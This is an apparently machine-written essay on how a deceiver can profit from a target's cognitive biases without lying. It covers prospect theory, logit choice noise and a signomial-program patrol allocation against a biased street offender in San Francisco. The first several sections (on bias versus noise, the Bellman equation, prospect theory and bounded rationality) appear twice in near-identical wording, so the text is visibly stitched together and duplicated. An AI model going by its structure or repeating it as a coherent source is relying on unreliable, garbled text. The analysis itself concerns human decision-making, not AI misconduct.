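# Exploiting human cognitive bias: models of deception that explain bad choices by bias

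## Biases, noise and false beliefs as explanations of a bad choice

Deception usually means a lie, in which one party asserts something false and another believes it and acts on it. A smaller literature in security research, behavioural economics and artificial intelligence studies how to profit from other people's mistakes without lying to them. Even with correct information, people make systematic, predictable errors of judgement, which psychologists call cognitive biases. For example, they overrate long shots and feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Anyone who can predict these errors can set prices or odds so that the other side loses something. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) have meanwhile built models in which the victim reasons well, but from false beliefs or tampered feedback.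 Both kinds of model can produce the same bad choice, so the choice alone is weak evidence of what went wrong.

The deceiver is the party that shapes the situation to profit, and the target is the party whose choices the deceiver tries to influence. Many papers use the term "adversary" instead, which is confusing because it can mean either side. In *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias*, Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2019) model police who assign patrol hours to mislead street criminals. They call the criminal, who is the target, the "adversary" and the police, who are the deceiver, "the defender".

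Suppose a shop offers each customer either two dollars off the bill or a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 dollars. The ticket is worth only one dollar on average, but a customer takes it. She may know the odds but give the small chance of winning too much weight, which is a bias. She may have been in a hurry and pointed at the wrong box, which is random error. She may have a false belief because the cashier told her that one ticket in twenty wins. She may have played last week, when the shop let extra tickets win to attract customers, and learned from this corrupted feedback that tickets pay. Finally, she may enjoy the draw enough to give up a dollar on average for it, in which case the choice looks bad only to an observer who has mistaken her goal.

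### What counts as the best choice

Most of the formal models take their standard of good choice from the Markov decision process (MDP), a description of step-by-step choice. An MDP has states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and rewards $R(s')$ for arriving there. A policy $\pi(s,a)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The expected immediate reward of an action is the average over the places it may lead:

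$$r_a(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

The customer is in a single state and has two actions, taking the discount or taking the ticket. The discount gives 2 for certain, and the ticket gives an expected 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1. The optimal policy is to take the discount with probability 1.

Where actions have later consequences, the value of a state has to include the value of what follows. The Bellman equation does this:

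$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s')+\delta V(s')\bigr],$$

with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for rewards that come later. The equation is a convenient map of the possible mistakes, because each of them alters a different part of it. Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Limited or Biased*, build simulated investors this way. Replacing the "max" with a partly random choice gives an investor who makes random errors. Shrinking $\delta$ gives a short-sighted one, and swapping the true $T$ for a wrong internal model gives one with false beliefs. Corrupted feedback, which they do not model, would enter through $R$.

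### Prospect theory

The bias in the customer's case has a well-known formula. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people value gambles, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers to it. The theory has two parts. A value function replaces each gain or loss $x$ with a felt value:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88}&x\ge 0\\-2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}&x<0.\end{cases}$$

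The exponent below 1 makes each further dollar count for less. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what prize would make them accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the median answer was 202 dollars.

The other part is a weighting function, which replaces each stated probability $p$ with a decision weight:

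$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

The weight equals the probability when $\gamma=1$. When $\gamma$ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and large ones too little. Wu and colleagues use a simple form in which the perceived value of a gamble is the sum of $v(x)\,w(p)$ over its outcomes.

With $\gamma=0.6$, the numerator is $0.01^{0.6}\approx 0.063$ and the denominator is about 1.097, so the ticket's 1 per cent chance of winning gets a weight of about 0.057. The prize has a perceived value of $100^{0.88}\approx 57.5$, which gives the ticket a perceived value of about 3.3. A sure dollar has a perceived value of exactly 1, so the customer strongly prefers the ticket, although the two are worth the same on average. She prefers it even to two sure dollars, which have a perceived value of only 1.84. The weighting causes this preference,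 since with the true probability the curved value function would have put the ticket at about 0.58, below the sure dollar.

These numbers are medians from 25 graduate students, who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. The median $\gamma$ for gains was 0.61, which Wu and colleagues round to 0.6. The general pattern was strong, with 22 of the 25 students taking risks for gains at low probabilities and avoiding them at high ones, and doing the reverse for losses. But Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and the ticket's odds fall outside that range. They warn that people may greatly overweight very small chances or neglect them altogether. In their data, the median student valued a 1 per cent chance of 200 dollars at 10 dollars in cash, where the fitted formula gives about 7.45, and a 1 per cent chance of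 400 dollars at 12, where it gives about 15. For such small chances, the data support the direction of the error well but not its size, which a deceiver would need to compute a profit from rare prizes.

The 1992 version of the theory applies $w$ to cumulative probabilities (the chance of doing at least this well), while Wu and colleagues apply it to each outcome separately. The two versions give the same result for a ticket with a single prize, but can give different results when there are several possible outcomes, even with the same parameters.

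### Limited reasoning and random error

Not every departure from the best choice is a bias in this sense. Liu and colleagues trace bounded rationality to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people with limited information and processing power settle for a satisfactory option instead of searching for the best. *Deceptive Games* (Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) connects this idea directly to deception, using video games designed to trap game-playing programs. It sets aside games that withhold or falsify information and asks whether a player who can see the full state and the rules can still be tricked. A player with unlimited computation could not be, because an exhaustive search would find the best strategy. Real players use shortcuts, and a designer can build a game in which those shortcuts fail. In the game *SisterSaviour*, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing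 one earns only 1, but a player who rescues all three can then defeat enemies worth 14 points each. A program that looks only a few moves ahead kills the hostages and loses.

The usual mathematical treatment of bounded rationality is much simpler than a story about shortcuts. It keeps the correct values and makes the choice noisy. Under the logit choice rule (also called the Boltzmann or softmax rule), a person who assigns value $Q(a)$ to each action chooses with probability

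$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches the best action. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) brought such rules into game theory in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. They call the noisy reply a "quantal response", and in a quantal response equilibrium each player correctly anticipates how noisy the others are. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) stress in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that the rule makes errors that lose more payoff rarer than errors that lose less.

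The customer example shows why such noise is not a bias. If she values the ticket and the discount correctly, at 1 and 2, she takes the ticket 50 per cent of the time at $\beta=0$, 27 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 5 per cent at $\beta=3$. If she uses the prospect-theory values, 3.31 and 1.84, the figures are 50, 81 and 99 per cent. Random error alone can make her pick the worse option often, but never more often than the better one, and the error shrinks as she takes more care. With the bias, taking more care makes her pick the worse option more often, because she follows a wrong valuation more faithfully.

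This clean separation depends on the assumption that the errors on different options are independent and follow the same distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues answer that this is true only without that assumption. They give the example of an error term that averages zero but usually favours the inferior option. I think such a term is effectively a bias when it is used in a model of the target.

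## Biases, noise and false beliefs as explanations of a bad choice

Deception usually means telling someone a falsehood that they believe and act on. A smaller literature in security research, behavioural economics and artificial intelligence studies how to profit from people's mistakes without lying to them. People depart in systematic, predictable ways from the judgement that correct information supports, and psychologists call these departures cognitive biases. For example, people overrate long shots and feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Anyone who can predict a bias can set prices or odds so that the other side loses out. Researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards) have also built models in which the victim reasons well, but from false beliefs or tampered feedback. Both kinds of model can produce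 the same bad choice, so the choice alone is weak evidence of what went wrong.

The deceiver is the party that shapes the situation in order to profit, and the target is the party whose choices the deceiver tries to influence. Many papers speak instead of an "adversary", which is confusing because it can mean either side. *Reward-Based Deception with Cognitive Bias* (Wu, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2019) models police who place patrol hours to mislead street criminals. It calls the criminal, who is the target, the "adversary" and the police, who are the deceiver, "the defender".

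Suppose a shop offers each customer either two dollars off the bill or a ticket with a 1 per cent chance of paying 100 dollars. The ticket is worth one dollar on average, but a customer takes it. She may know the odds and still give the 1 per cent chance too much weight, which is a bias. She may have been in a hurry and pointed at the wrong option, which is random error. The cashier may have given her a false belief by telling her that one ticket in twenty wins. She may have played last week, when the shop let extra tickets win to attract customers, and learned from that corrupted feedback that tickets are worth taking. Or she may enjoy the draw enough to give up a dollar for it, in which case the choice looks bad only to an observer who has mistaken her goal.

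### What counts as the best choice

Most of the formal models take their standard of good choice from the Markov decision process (MDP), a description of step-by-step choice. An MDP has states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $T(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and rewards $R(s')$ for arriving there. A policy $\pi(s,a)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state. The expected immediate reward of an action is the average over the places it may lead:

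$$r_a(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,R(s').$$

The customer is in a single state and can choose either the discount or the ticket. The discount gives 2 for certain, and the ticket gives 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1 on average, so the optimal policy is to choose the discount with probability 1.

Where actions have later consequences, the value of a state has to include the value of what follows. The Bellman equation does this:

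$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s')+\delta V(s')\bigr],$$

with a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1 for rewards that come later. The equation is a convenient map of the possible mistakes, because they alter different parts of it. Liu, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2022), in *Limited or Biased*, build simulated investors this way. Replacing the "max" with a partly random choice gives an investor who makes random errors. Shrinking $\delta$ gives a short-sighted one, and swapping the true $T$ for a wrong internal model gives one with false beliefs. Corrupted feedback, which they do not model, would enter through $R$.

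### Prospect theory

The bias in the customer's case has a well-known formula. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979, describes how people value gambles, and Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put numbers to it. A value function replaces each gain or loss $x$ with a felt value:

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88}&x\ge 0\\-2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}&x<0.\end{cases}$$

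Because the exponent is below 1, each additional dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The factor 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what prize would make them accept an even chance of losing 100 dollars, the median answer was 202 dollars.

A weighting function then replaces each stated probability $p$ with a decision weight:

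$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

When $\gamma=1$, the weight equals the probability. The values that fit people's choices are below 1, and they give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Wu and colleagues use a simple form in which the perceived value of a gamble is the sum of $v(x)\,w(p)$ over its outcomes.

With $\gamma=0.6$, the numerator is $0.01^{0.6}\approx 0.063$ and the denominator is about 1.097, so the ticket's 1 per cent chance of winning gets a weight of about 0.057. The prize has a perceived value of $100^{0.88}\approx 57.5$, which gives the ticket a perceived value of about 3.3. A sure dollar has a perceived value of exactly 1, so a customer strongly prefers the ticket to a dollar in cash, although the two are worth the same on average. She prefers it even to two sure dollars, which have a perceived value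 of only 1.84. This preference is due entirely to the probability weighting. With the true probability, the curved value function would give the ticket a perceived value of about 0.58, less than that of the sure dollar.

The estimates, including the $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains, are medians from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure amounts in three one-hour sessions. For gains, students generally took risks at low probabilities and avoided them at high ones, and for losses they did the reverse. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole pattern. But Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit only for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may greatly overweight very small chances or neglect them altogether. The ticket's chance of winning falls outside that range. The median student valued a 1 per cent chance of 200 dollars at 10 dollars in cash,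 where the fitted formula gives about 7.45, and a 1 per cent chance of 400 dollars at 12, where it gives about 15. The evidence here therefore supports the direction of the error well but not its size, which matters to a deceiver who wants to compute a profit from rare prizes.

The 1992 version of the theory applies $w$ to cumulative probabilities (the chance of doing at least this well), while Wu and colleagues apply it to the probability of each outcome separately. The two versions give the same result for a ticket with a single prize, but their results can differ when there are several possible prizes.

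### Limited reasoning and random error

Liu and colleagues trace bounded rationality to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people with limited information and processing power settle for a satisfactory option instead of finding the best one. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) connect this idea to deception in *Deceptive Games*, where they design video games to trap game-playing programs. They exclude games that withhold or falsify information, so the player sees the full state and the rules. A designer could not trick a player with unlimited computation, because an exhaustive search would find the best strategy. But real players use shortcuts, and a designer can build a game in which those shortcuts fail. In *SisterSaviour*, killing a hostage earns 2 points and rescuing one earns only 1, but a player who rescues all three can then defeat an enemy worth 14. A program that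 goes for the nearest points kills the hostages and loses.

The usual mathematical treatment of bounded rationality is much cruder. It keeps the correct values and makes the choice noisy. Under the logit choice rule (also called the Boltzmann or softmax rule), a person who assigns value $Q(a)$ to each action chooses with probability

$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q(a')}}.$$

At $\beta=0$ every action is equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the choice approaches the best action. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, built an equilibrium theory of games on such noisy choices, or "quantal responses". In their theory, each player also allows for the noise in the others' choices. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, stress that under these rules, errors that lose a lot of payoff are rarer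 than errors that lose little.

The customer example shows how such noise differs from a bias. If she values the options correctly, at 1 for the ticket and 2 for the discount, she takes the ticket 50 per cent of the time at $\beta=0$, 27 per cent at $\beta=1$ and 5 per cent at $\beta=3$. If she uses the prospect-theory values, 3.31 and 1.84, the figures are 50, 81 and 99 per cent. Random error alone can make her pick the worse option often, but never more often than the better one, and its effect shrinks as she chooses more carefully. With the bias, choosing more carefully makes her pick the worse option more often, because she follows the wrong values more closely.

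This clean separation depends on the assumption that the errors on different options are independent and follow the same distribution. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok objected in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only if one drops the assumption. They give the example of an error term that averages zero but can favour the inferior option most of the time, which is effectively a bias.

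Wu and colleagues use an older and simpler rule, the Luce ratio rule, in which the probability of an action is its perceived reward divided by the sum of all perceived rewards. It works only for positive rewards, and adding the same constant to every reward changes the probabilities. It is also very noisy. In their two-action example, action $a$ is worth 2.3 and action $b$ 2.5, but the target perceives them as worth 2.07 and 1.86. (The paper's text at one point calls $a$ the richer action, which contradicts these numbers.) Under the ratio rule, the target chooses $a$ 53 per cent of the time, and with correct perceptions it would choose $a$ 48 per cent of the time. Compared with always taking $b$, the biased target loses about 0.105 on average and the unbiased one 0.096. Roughly nine-tenths of the biased target's loss therefore comes from noise in the choice rule.

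Repeated choices also distinguish bias from noise. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe a commuter who takes route A four days running although route B is better. The logit rule treats each choice as an independent draw, so the four days don't change its prediction of route B for day five. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign probabilities to whole policies, so each observed trip makes a policy of taking A more likely. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, their model predicted real players far better than the logit rule did. The players were not necessarily biased in the psychologist's sense, because muscle memory and limited computation, which Laidlaw and Dragan also list, produce consistent mistakes too. By contrast, Liu and colleagues class limited reasoning as random error and bias as systematic error. Their division is useful for building models, but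 real limits on reasoning often push choices in a particular direction, as the hostage game shows. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that noisy rationality cannot cover all the ways people fail to act optimally.

### Biases without a standard formula

Loss aversion and probability weighting come with parameters. Work on deception also draws on biases that researchers more often describe in words:

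- Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and trust evidence that fits what one already believes, and to discount the rest.
- The fundamental attribution error is the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character when their circumstances would explain it.
- The sunk-cost fallacy is persisting with a course of action because of what one has already spent on it, although no later choice can recover the expense.
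- Base-rate neglect is judging how likely something is from the details of the case while ignoring how common it is in general.
- Availability bias is judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

### What a choice can reveal about its cause

Someone who knows that a lottery ticket has a 1 per cent chance of winning but gives that chance a weight of 0.057 will make the same purchase as someone who sincerely believes that one ticket in twenty wins. The bias and the false belief can also be modelled in the same way. Liu and colleagues give their prospect-biased investor a distorted internal model of the probabilities, which is also how they represent false beliefs. Printing the true odds on the ticket, however, should correct the false belief but not the bias. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) models the two kinds of cause separately,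 with beliefs as probabilities that the agent updates on evidence and inconsistency over time as a flaw in planning. One of its agents acts suboptimally whether she prefers the Vegetarian Cafe or the Donut Store, and the paper attributes this to her failure to foresee that she will abandon her own plan.

Goals are harder to infer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The customer may want money but misjudge the odds, or she may want to lose money and choose competently. Watching her in more situations need not help, and neither does preferring the simplest explanation, since some of the simplest are absurd, such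 as that she wants to do exactly what she does. An observer has to make assumptions about what people want or how they reason.

Under ordinary assumptions, though, experiments can rule out many explanations. Tversky and Kahneman's computer displayed the probabilities and the average payoff of each gamble, so a false belief about the odds is a poor explanation of their students' choices. A taste for long shots could still explain them. Another of Tversky and Kahneman's tests, with 156 money managers, is relevant to that kind of explanation. The managers chose between 25,000 dollars for certain and a bet on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. The bet paid 25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing from 30 to 35, and 75,000 above 35. Most (68 per cent) took the certain sum. When Tversky and Kahneman removed the 25,000 for a change below 30 from both options, 77 per cent preferred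 the bet. Someone who maximises expected value cannot switch when both options lose the same payment, whatever their fixed beliefs about the index and however they value each sum, yet 53 per cent of the managers did. Their choices can still be called rational if they valued certainty for its own sake, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that some explanation of this kind is always available.

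## Patrol hours placed against a biased offender

To profit from a bias, a deceiver has to settle on one explanation of why the target chooses badly, put numbers to it and act on the forecast. Wu and colleagues do this for street crime. Police have a fixed number of patrol hours to spread over a neighbourhood, and an offender wanders through it looking for easy gains. The police know how he misjudges his options and choose the hours to keep his total gain as low as possible, without hiding the patrols or lying about them.

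The work is part of the research on Stackelberg security games, in which a defender commits to a plan and an attacker then responds. According to Wu and colleagues, the earlier games that allowed for distorted probabilities either gave the attacker a single move or did not let him travel between places.

### The offender and the police

The neighbourhood is an MDP whose states are street intersections and whose actions are directions to walk in. The police assign $U(s)$ patrol hours to each intersection $s$, and the hours must add up to a fixed budget $D$:

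$$\sum_s U(s)=D.$$

When the offender reaches an intersection, he gains a true reward $R(s)=g(U(s))$, which is also what his visit costs the police. He perceives a different reward, $R_h(s)=f(U(s))$. In the paper's simulation the two functions are

$$g(U(s))=\frac{C(s)}{U(s)},\qquad f(U(s))=\left(\frac{C(s)}{U(s)}\right)^{0.88},$$

where $C(s)$ is the number of recent crimes near the intersection. Doubling the patrol hours therefore halves the offender's gain, a relation for which the paper offers no data. The exponent is the one that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to gains. Every reward in the model is positive, since nobody ever arrests the offender, so loss aversion plays no part.

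A move may not take him where he intends, so he has to value a gamble over the places where he could end up. The perceived value of a move is the prospect-theory sum over those places:

$$r^h_a(s)=\sum_{s'}f(U(s'))\,w(T(s,a,s')).$$

He then chooses by the Luce ratio rule, in proportion to perceived value:

$$\pi(s,a)=\frac{r^h_a(s)}{\sum_{a'}r^h_{a'}(s)}.$$

The offender looks only one move ahead and remembers nothing. Wu and colleagues call such an offender opportunistic, meaning he has no particular target and takes what he finds.

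The police look further ahead. They add up his true gains over $H$ moves, working backwards from the last one, where $Q_H(s)=R(s)$:

$$Q_t(s)=R(s)+\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,Q_{t+1}(s').$$

Here $M(s,s')$ is the probability that a move from $s$ ends at $s'$. It is the average of $T(s,a,s')$ over his possible actions, weighted by $\pi(s,a)$.

The police want the patrol hours that minimise $Q$, the average of $Q_0(s)$ over the offender's possible starting points. They must also keep the probability that he reaches any of a set of sensitive intersections, $S_s$, within $H$ moves at or below $\lambda$. What he gains on arrival is always the true reward, and the perceived rewards enter $Q$ only through $\pi$, so his bias can help the police only by changing where he goes.

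The evidence for the proportional choice rule is thin. Wu and colleagues write that researchers have observed such behaviour in urban crime, citing *A Statistical Model of Criminal Behavior* (Short, D'Orsogna and colleagues, 2008). That paper mathematically models offenders who drift toward attractive targets. As Zipkin, Short and Bertozzi point out, it does not explicitly include police, so it can't show how offenders respond to patrols. *Defending Against Opportunistic Criminals* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues) uses a more general rule, which raises each value to a power $k$ before taking the proportions. At $k=0$ the offender chooses completely at random, at $k=1$ he follows Wu and colleagues' rule, and as $k$ grows he comes closer to always taking the option he values most.

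### Finding the hours

The patrol hours determine the rewards, the rewards determine the offender's choices, and his choices determine which intersections need the hours. Wu and colleagues express this circular dependence as a single optimisation problem of a type called a signomial program.

In geometric programming, a monomial is a positive number multiplied by powers of positive variables, such as $48\,U^{-1}$. A sum of monomials is a posynomial, or a signomial if some of the coefficients may be negative. A geometric program minimises a posynomial while keeping other posynomials at or below 1 and holding some monomials equal to 1. Replacing each variable with an exponential and taking logarithms makes the program convex, so a solver that can't improve its answer by small steps has found the best one.

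Most of the patrol problem already has this form. The reward $C(s)/U(s)$ is a monomial. The equation for the accumulated cost becomes an inequality,

$$Q_t(s)\ \ge\ R(s)+\sum_{s'}M(s,s')\,Q_{t+1}(s'),$$

and dividing both sides by $Q_t(s)$ leaves a posynomial that must be at most 1. Nothing is lost by using an inequality, because the minimisation pushes $Q_t(s)$ down until the two sides meet. The probability of reaching a sensitive intersection gets the same treatment, with a value of 1 at the sensitive intersections themselves.

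Two conditions don't fit. The budget sets a sum of hours equal to a constant, and a geometric program allows only single monomials in its equations. This one is fairly harmless. If the police increased all the hours by the same percentage, every reward would fall and the offender's choices would stay the same, so they would always use the whole budget even if the condition said "at most $D$". The choice rule is the real obstacle. Multiplied out, it reads

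$$\pi(s,a)\sum_{a'}r^h_{a'}(s)=r^h_a(s),$$

with a sum on each side. Moving everything to one side produces negative coefficients, which is what makes the problem a signomial program. Such problems are not convex in general, and no efficient method is known for finding the best of all solutions.

Wu and colleagues settle for a local optimum, a solution that no small change in the hours would improve. Their method replaces each troublesome sum $F$ with a monomial that matches it at the current guess $\hat x$:

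$$\hat F(x)=F(\hat x)\prod_i\left(\frac{x_i}{\hat x_i}\right)^{a_i},\qquad a_i=\frac{\hat x_i}{F(\hat x)}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(\hat x).$$

The exponent $a_i$ is the percentage by which the sum grows when $x_i$ grows by 1 per cent. Suppose there are only two intersections, with 300 and 100 hours. The sum $U_1+U_2$ becomes $400\,(U_1/300)^{0.75}(U_2/100)^{0.25}$. If the police shift 10 hours from the second intersection to the first, the monomial gives 399.3, very close to the true total of 400. If they shift 100 hours the other way, it gives only 351. The approximation is good near the current guess and poor far from it, so the program has to repeat the process:

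1. Rescale the hours so that they add up to the budget.
2. Calculate the offender's choice probabilities from those hours.
3. Fit monomials to the troublesome sums at this point.
4. Solve the resulting geometric program to get new hours, and start again.

The procedure stops when a round changes the total cost by less than 0.0001. The first guess may break the cap on sensitive intersections, so Wu and colleagues multiply the cap by a new variable $\tau\ge1$, which loosens it enough to admit any starting point. They add a penalty on $\tau$ to the cost and increase the penalty every round to force the cap back to its intended level.

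### The reversal in the small example

In the two-action example from the previous section, the target prefers action $a$, worth 2.3, to action $b$, worth 2.5, because he perceives $a$ as worth 2.07 and $b$ as worth 1.86. The conference version by Wu and colleagues gives the outcomes behind these values. Action $a$ leads to a place worth 5 with probability 0.1 and to one worth 2 with probability 0.9. Action $b$ leads with equal probability to one of two places, each worth 2.5.

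So $b$ gives the target 2.5 for certain, and only the place is uncertain. The formula weights each place separately, so it penalises $b$ heavily, which is odd for a theory about misjudged risk. A probability of 0.5 gets a weight of about 0.416, so the two weights add up to only 0.83, and the perceived value of $b$ is 2.24 × 0.83 ≈ 1.86. If the target treated the two places as a single certain outcome, the perceived value of $b$ would be 2.24 and he would correctly prefer it.

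The example works better under the 1992 version of prospect theory, which weights cumulative probabilities, so the weights for gains add up to 1. The perceived value of $b$ is 2.24. For $a$, the prize of 5 gets a weight of 0.188 and the prize of 2 gets the remaining 0.812, for a total of 2.27. The target still prefers the worse action, but by about 1 per cent instead of 11.

How much he loses by this mistake depends on how closely he follows his preferences. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' general rule to the paper's perceived values.

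| Exponent $k$ | Chance of taking $a$ with true values | Chance of taking $a$ with perceived values | Expected reward with true values | Expected reward with perceived values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.400 | 2.400 |
| 1 (Wu and colleagues) | 0.479 | 0.526 | 2.404 | 2.395 |
| 10 | 0.303 | 0.741 | 2.439 | 2.352 |
| Always the preferred action | 0 | 1 | 2.500 | 2.300 |

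At $k=1$, about nine-tenths of the biased target's loss comes from randomness. Even with correct values, he would do hardly better than by tossing a coin. A target who always took the action he perceived as better would lose 0.2, all of it because of the bias. The bias causes more of the loss than the randomness only once $k$ passes a point between 7 and 8. In *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, Abbasi, Short and colleagues fitted the same kind of rule to people playing a patrol game and got an exponent of 1.20. If real offenders are like those players, they are near the low-$k$ end of the table, where randomness causes most of the loss.

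### The San Francisco simulation

For a realistic case, Wu and colleagues took 35 intersections in north-east San Francisco, in seven rows of five, and counted the crimes within 500 feet of each during the first four weeks of October 2018. The police have 400 patrol hours. The offender is equally likely to start at any intersection and makes 20 moves, each to a neighbouring intersection. He arrives where he intended with probability at least 0.95 and otherwise ends up at another neighbour. Three intersections are sensitive, and the probability that he reaches them must be at most 0.3.

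The program started from an even split of the hours and converged after 32 rounds, which took 230 seconds. The expected cost was 117.15, and the probability of reaching a sensitive intersection was 0.192. Wu and colleagues observe that the sensitive intersections and those with more crime received more hours. One sensitive intersection, with 48 crimes, received 106 hours, more than a quarter of the total.

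The cost is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. It covers 21 visits, counting the starting point, so the offender gains about 5.58 per visit. An even split would put 11.4 hours at every intersection and would give the same cost, 117.15, if the intersections he visited had an average of about 64 crimes. The program started from that split, so its cost would have been easy to report, but the preprint doesn't give it. The preprint also omits the cost against a rational offender and against one who chooses proportionally with correct values, and it reports no tests on people. Wu and colleagues presented the work at the 2019 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, and the closing discussion and conclusion of their conference version don't mention any such comparisons or tests either. The simulation shows that the method can produce an allocation for a network of this size,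 but not that the allocation is better than a simple one or that the offender's bias makes it better.

Three of the 35 starting points are sensitive intersections, which accounts for 0.086 of the 0.192 probability whatever the police do. An offender who starts elsewhere reaches a sensitive intersection with a probability of about 0.12.

The 106 hours at the sensitive intersection are harder to explain. They reduce the offender's gain there to 48/106, or about 0.45, far below the average of 5.58. Moving one of those hours to the intersection with the highest reward would barely raise the gain at the sensitive intersection but would lower the gain at the other by much more, and the offender would be a little more likely to go where he gains least. He would reach sensitive intersections slightly more often, but 0.192 is well below the cap. On these numbers, the allocation doesn't look like even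 a local optimum of the problem as stated. Perhaps the penalty on $\tau$ led the program to assign heavy patrols to sensitive intersections in the early rounds, and the program stopped before later rounds could undo them.

### What the bias is worth to the police

The formulas give a rough answer to the question the simulation leaves open. If an offender always arrives where he intends, the perceived value of a move is $R^{0.88}$, and he chooses in proportion to it. An offender with correct values would behave in exactly the same way under the rule of Zhang and colleagues with $k=0.88$. The curved value function therefore makes him act like an unbiased person who chooses a little more randomly, and no one could tell the two apart from a record of their movements.

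Probability weighting works in the same direction. Suppose the offender is at an intersection with four neighbours and reaches the intended one with probability 0.95 and each of the others with probability 0.05/3. With $\gamma=0.6$, the intended neighbour gets a weight of 0.78 and each of the others about 0.076, more than four times its true probability. He therefore thinks his choice of direction matters less than it does. If one neighbour is worth 8 and the other three are worth 4 each, an unbiased offender under the proportional rule would head for the best one 39 per cent of the time. The biased offender does so 34 per cent of the time, and a purely random one 25 per cent.

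The offender still ranks the four directions correctly if each carries the same risk of a slip and the slips are evenly spread, because the distortion then affects every direction alike. The reversal in the two-action example came from comparing a long shot with a safe option, which the offender in the San Francisco simulation never has to do if the slips there are even.

This matters for the police because they can already plan for a noisy offender without knowing any psychology. Take a town with only two corners, one with 40 crimes and one with 10, and let the police have 10 hours. The offender makes a single choice and always arrives where he intends. The best allocation depends on how he chooses:

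| How the offender chooses | Best number of hours at the busy corner | Cost to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more rewarding corner | 8.00 | 5.00 |
| In proportion to true rewards | 7.41 | 4.76 |
| In proportion to perceived rewards | 7.36 | 4.74 |
| At random | 6.67 | 4.50 |

If the police wrongly assume a fully rational offender, they put 8 hours at the busy corner and 2 at the quiet one. Both corners are then worth 5, so the loss is 5 whichever offender turns up. If the offender is in fact biased, police who allow for his randomness but don't know about his bias reduce the loss to 4.742. If they learn about the bias, they move less than three minutes of patrol time and the loss falls to 4.741. With a 5 per cent chance of arriving at the wrong corner, probability weighting also comes in, and knowing about the bias reduces the loss by slightly more, about 0.006.

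The larger simulation uses the same reward and choice formulas as the two-corner town, so I would expect most of any gain there to come from the offender's randomness too, although small differences could build up over 20 moves on a network of 35 intersections. The bias should matter more where the options differ in how risky they are, because police could then exploit an offender's taste for long shots, if he has one. He may not, since the players in the experiment by Abbasi and colleagues appeared to underweight small probabilities, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts.

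### Whether visible patrols deceive anyone

Wu and colleagues first define deception broadly as "a deliberate attempt to mislead or confuse adversaries" so that they choose strategies that favour the defender. In their own model, deception means more narrowly that the defender assigns limited resources to minimise the adversary's expected reward, while the adversary expects more because his view of rewards is biased. They explicitly contrast this with hiding sensitive information.

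*Hypothesis Testing Game for Cyber Deception* (2018) defines deception more strictly, as a technique for misleading people or computer systems by "manipulating beliefs and information". The patrols don't meet this definition because the offender's perceived reward depends on the actual patrol hours. Publishing the patrol schedule would therefore change nothing in the model.

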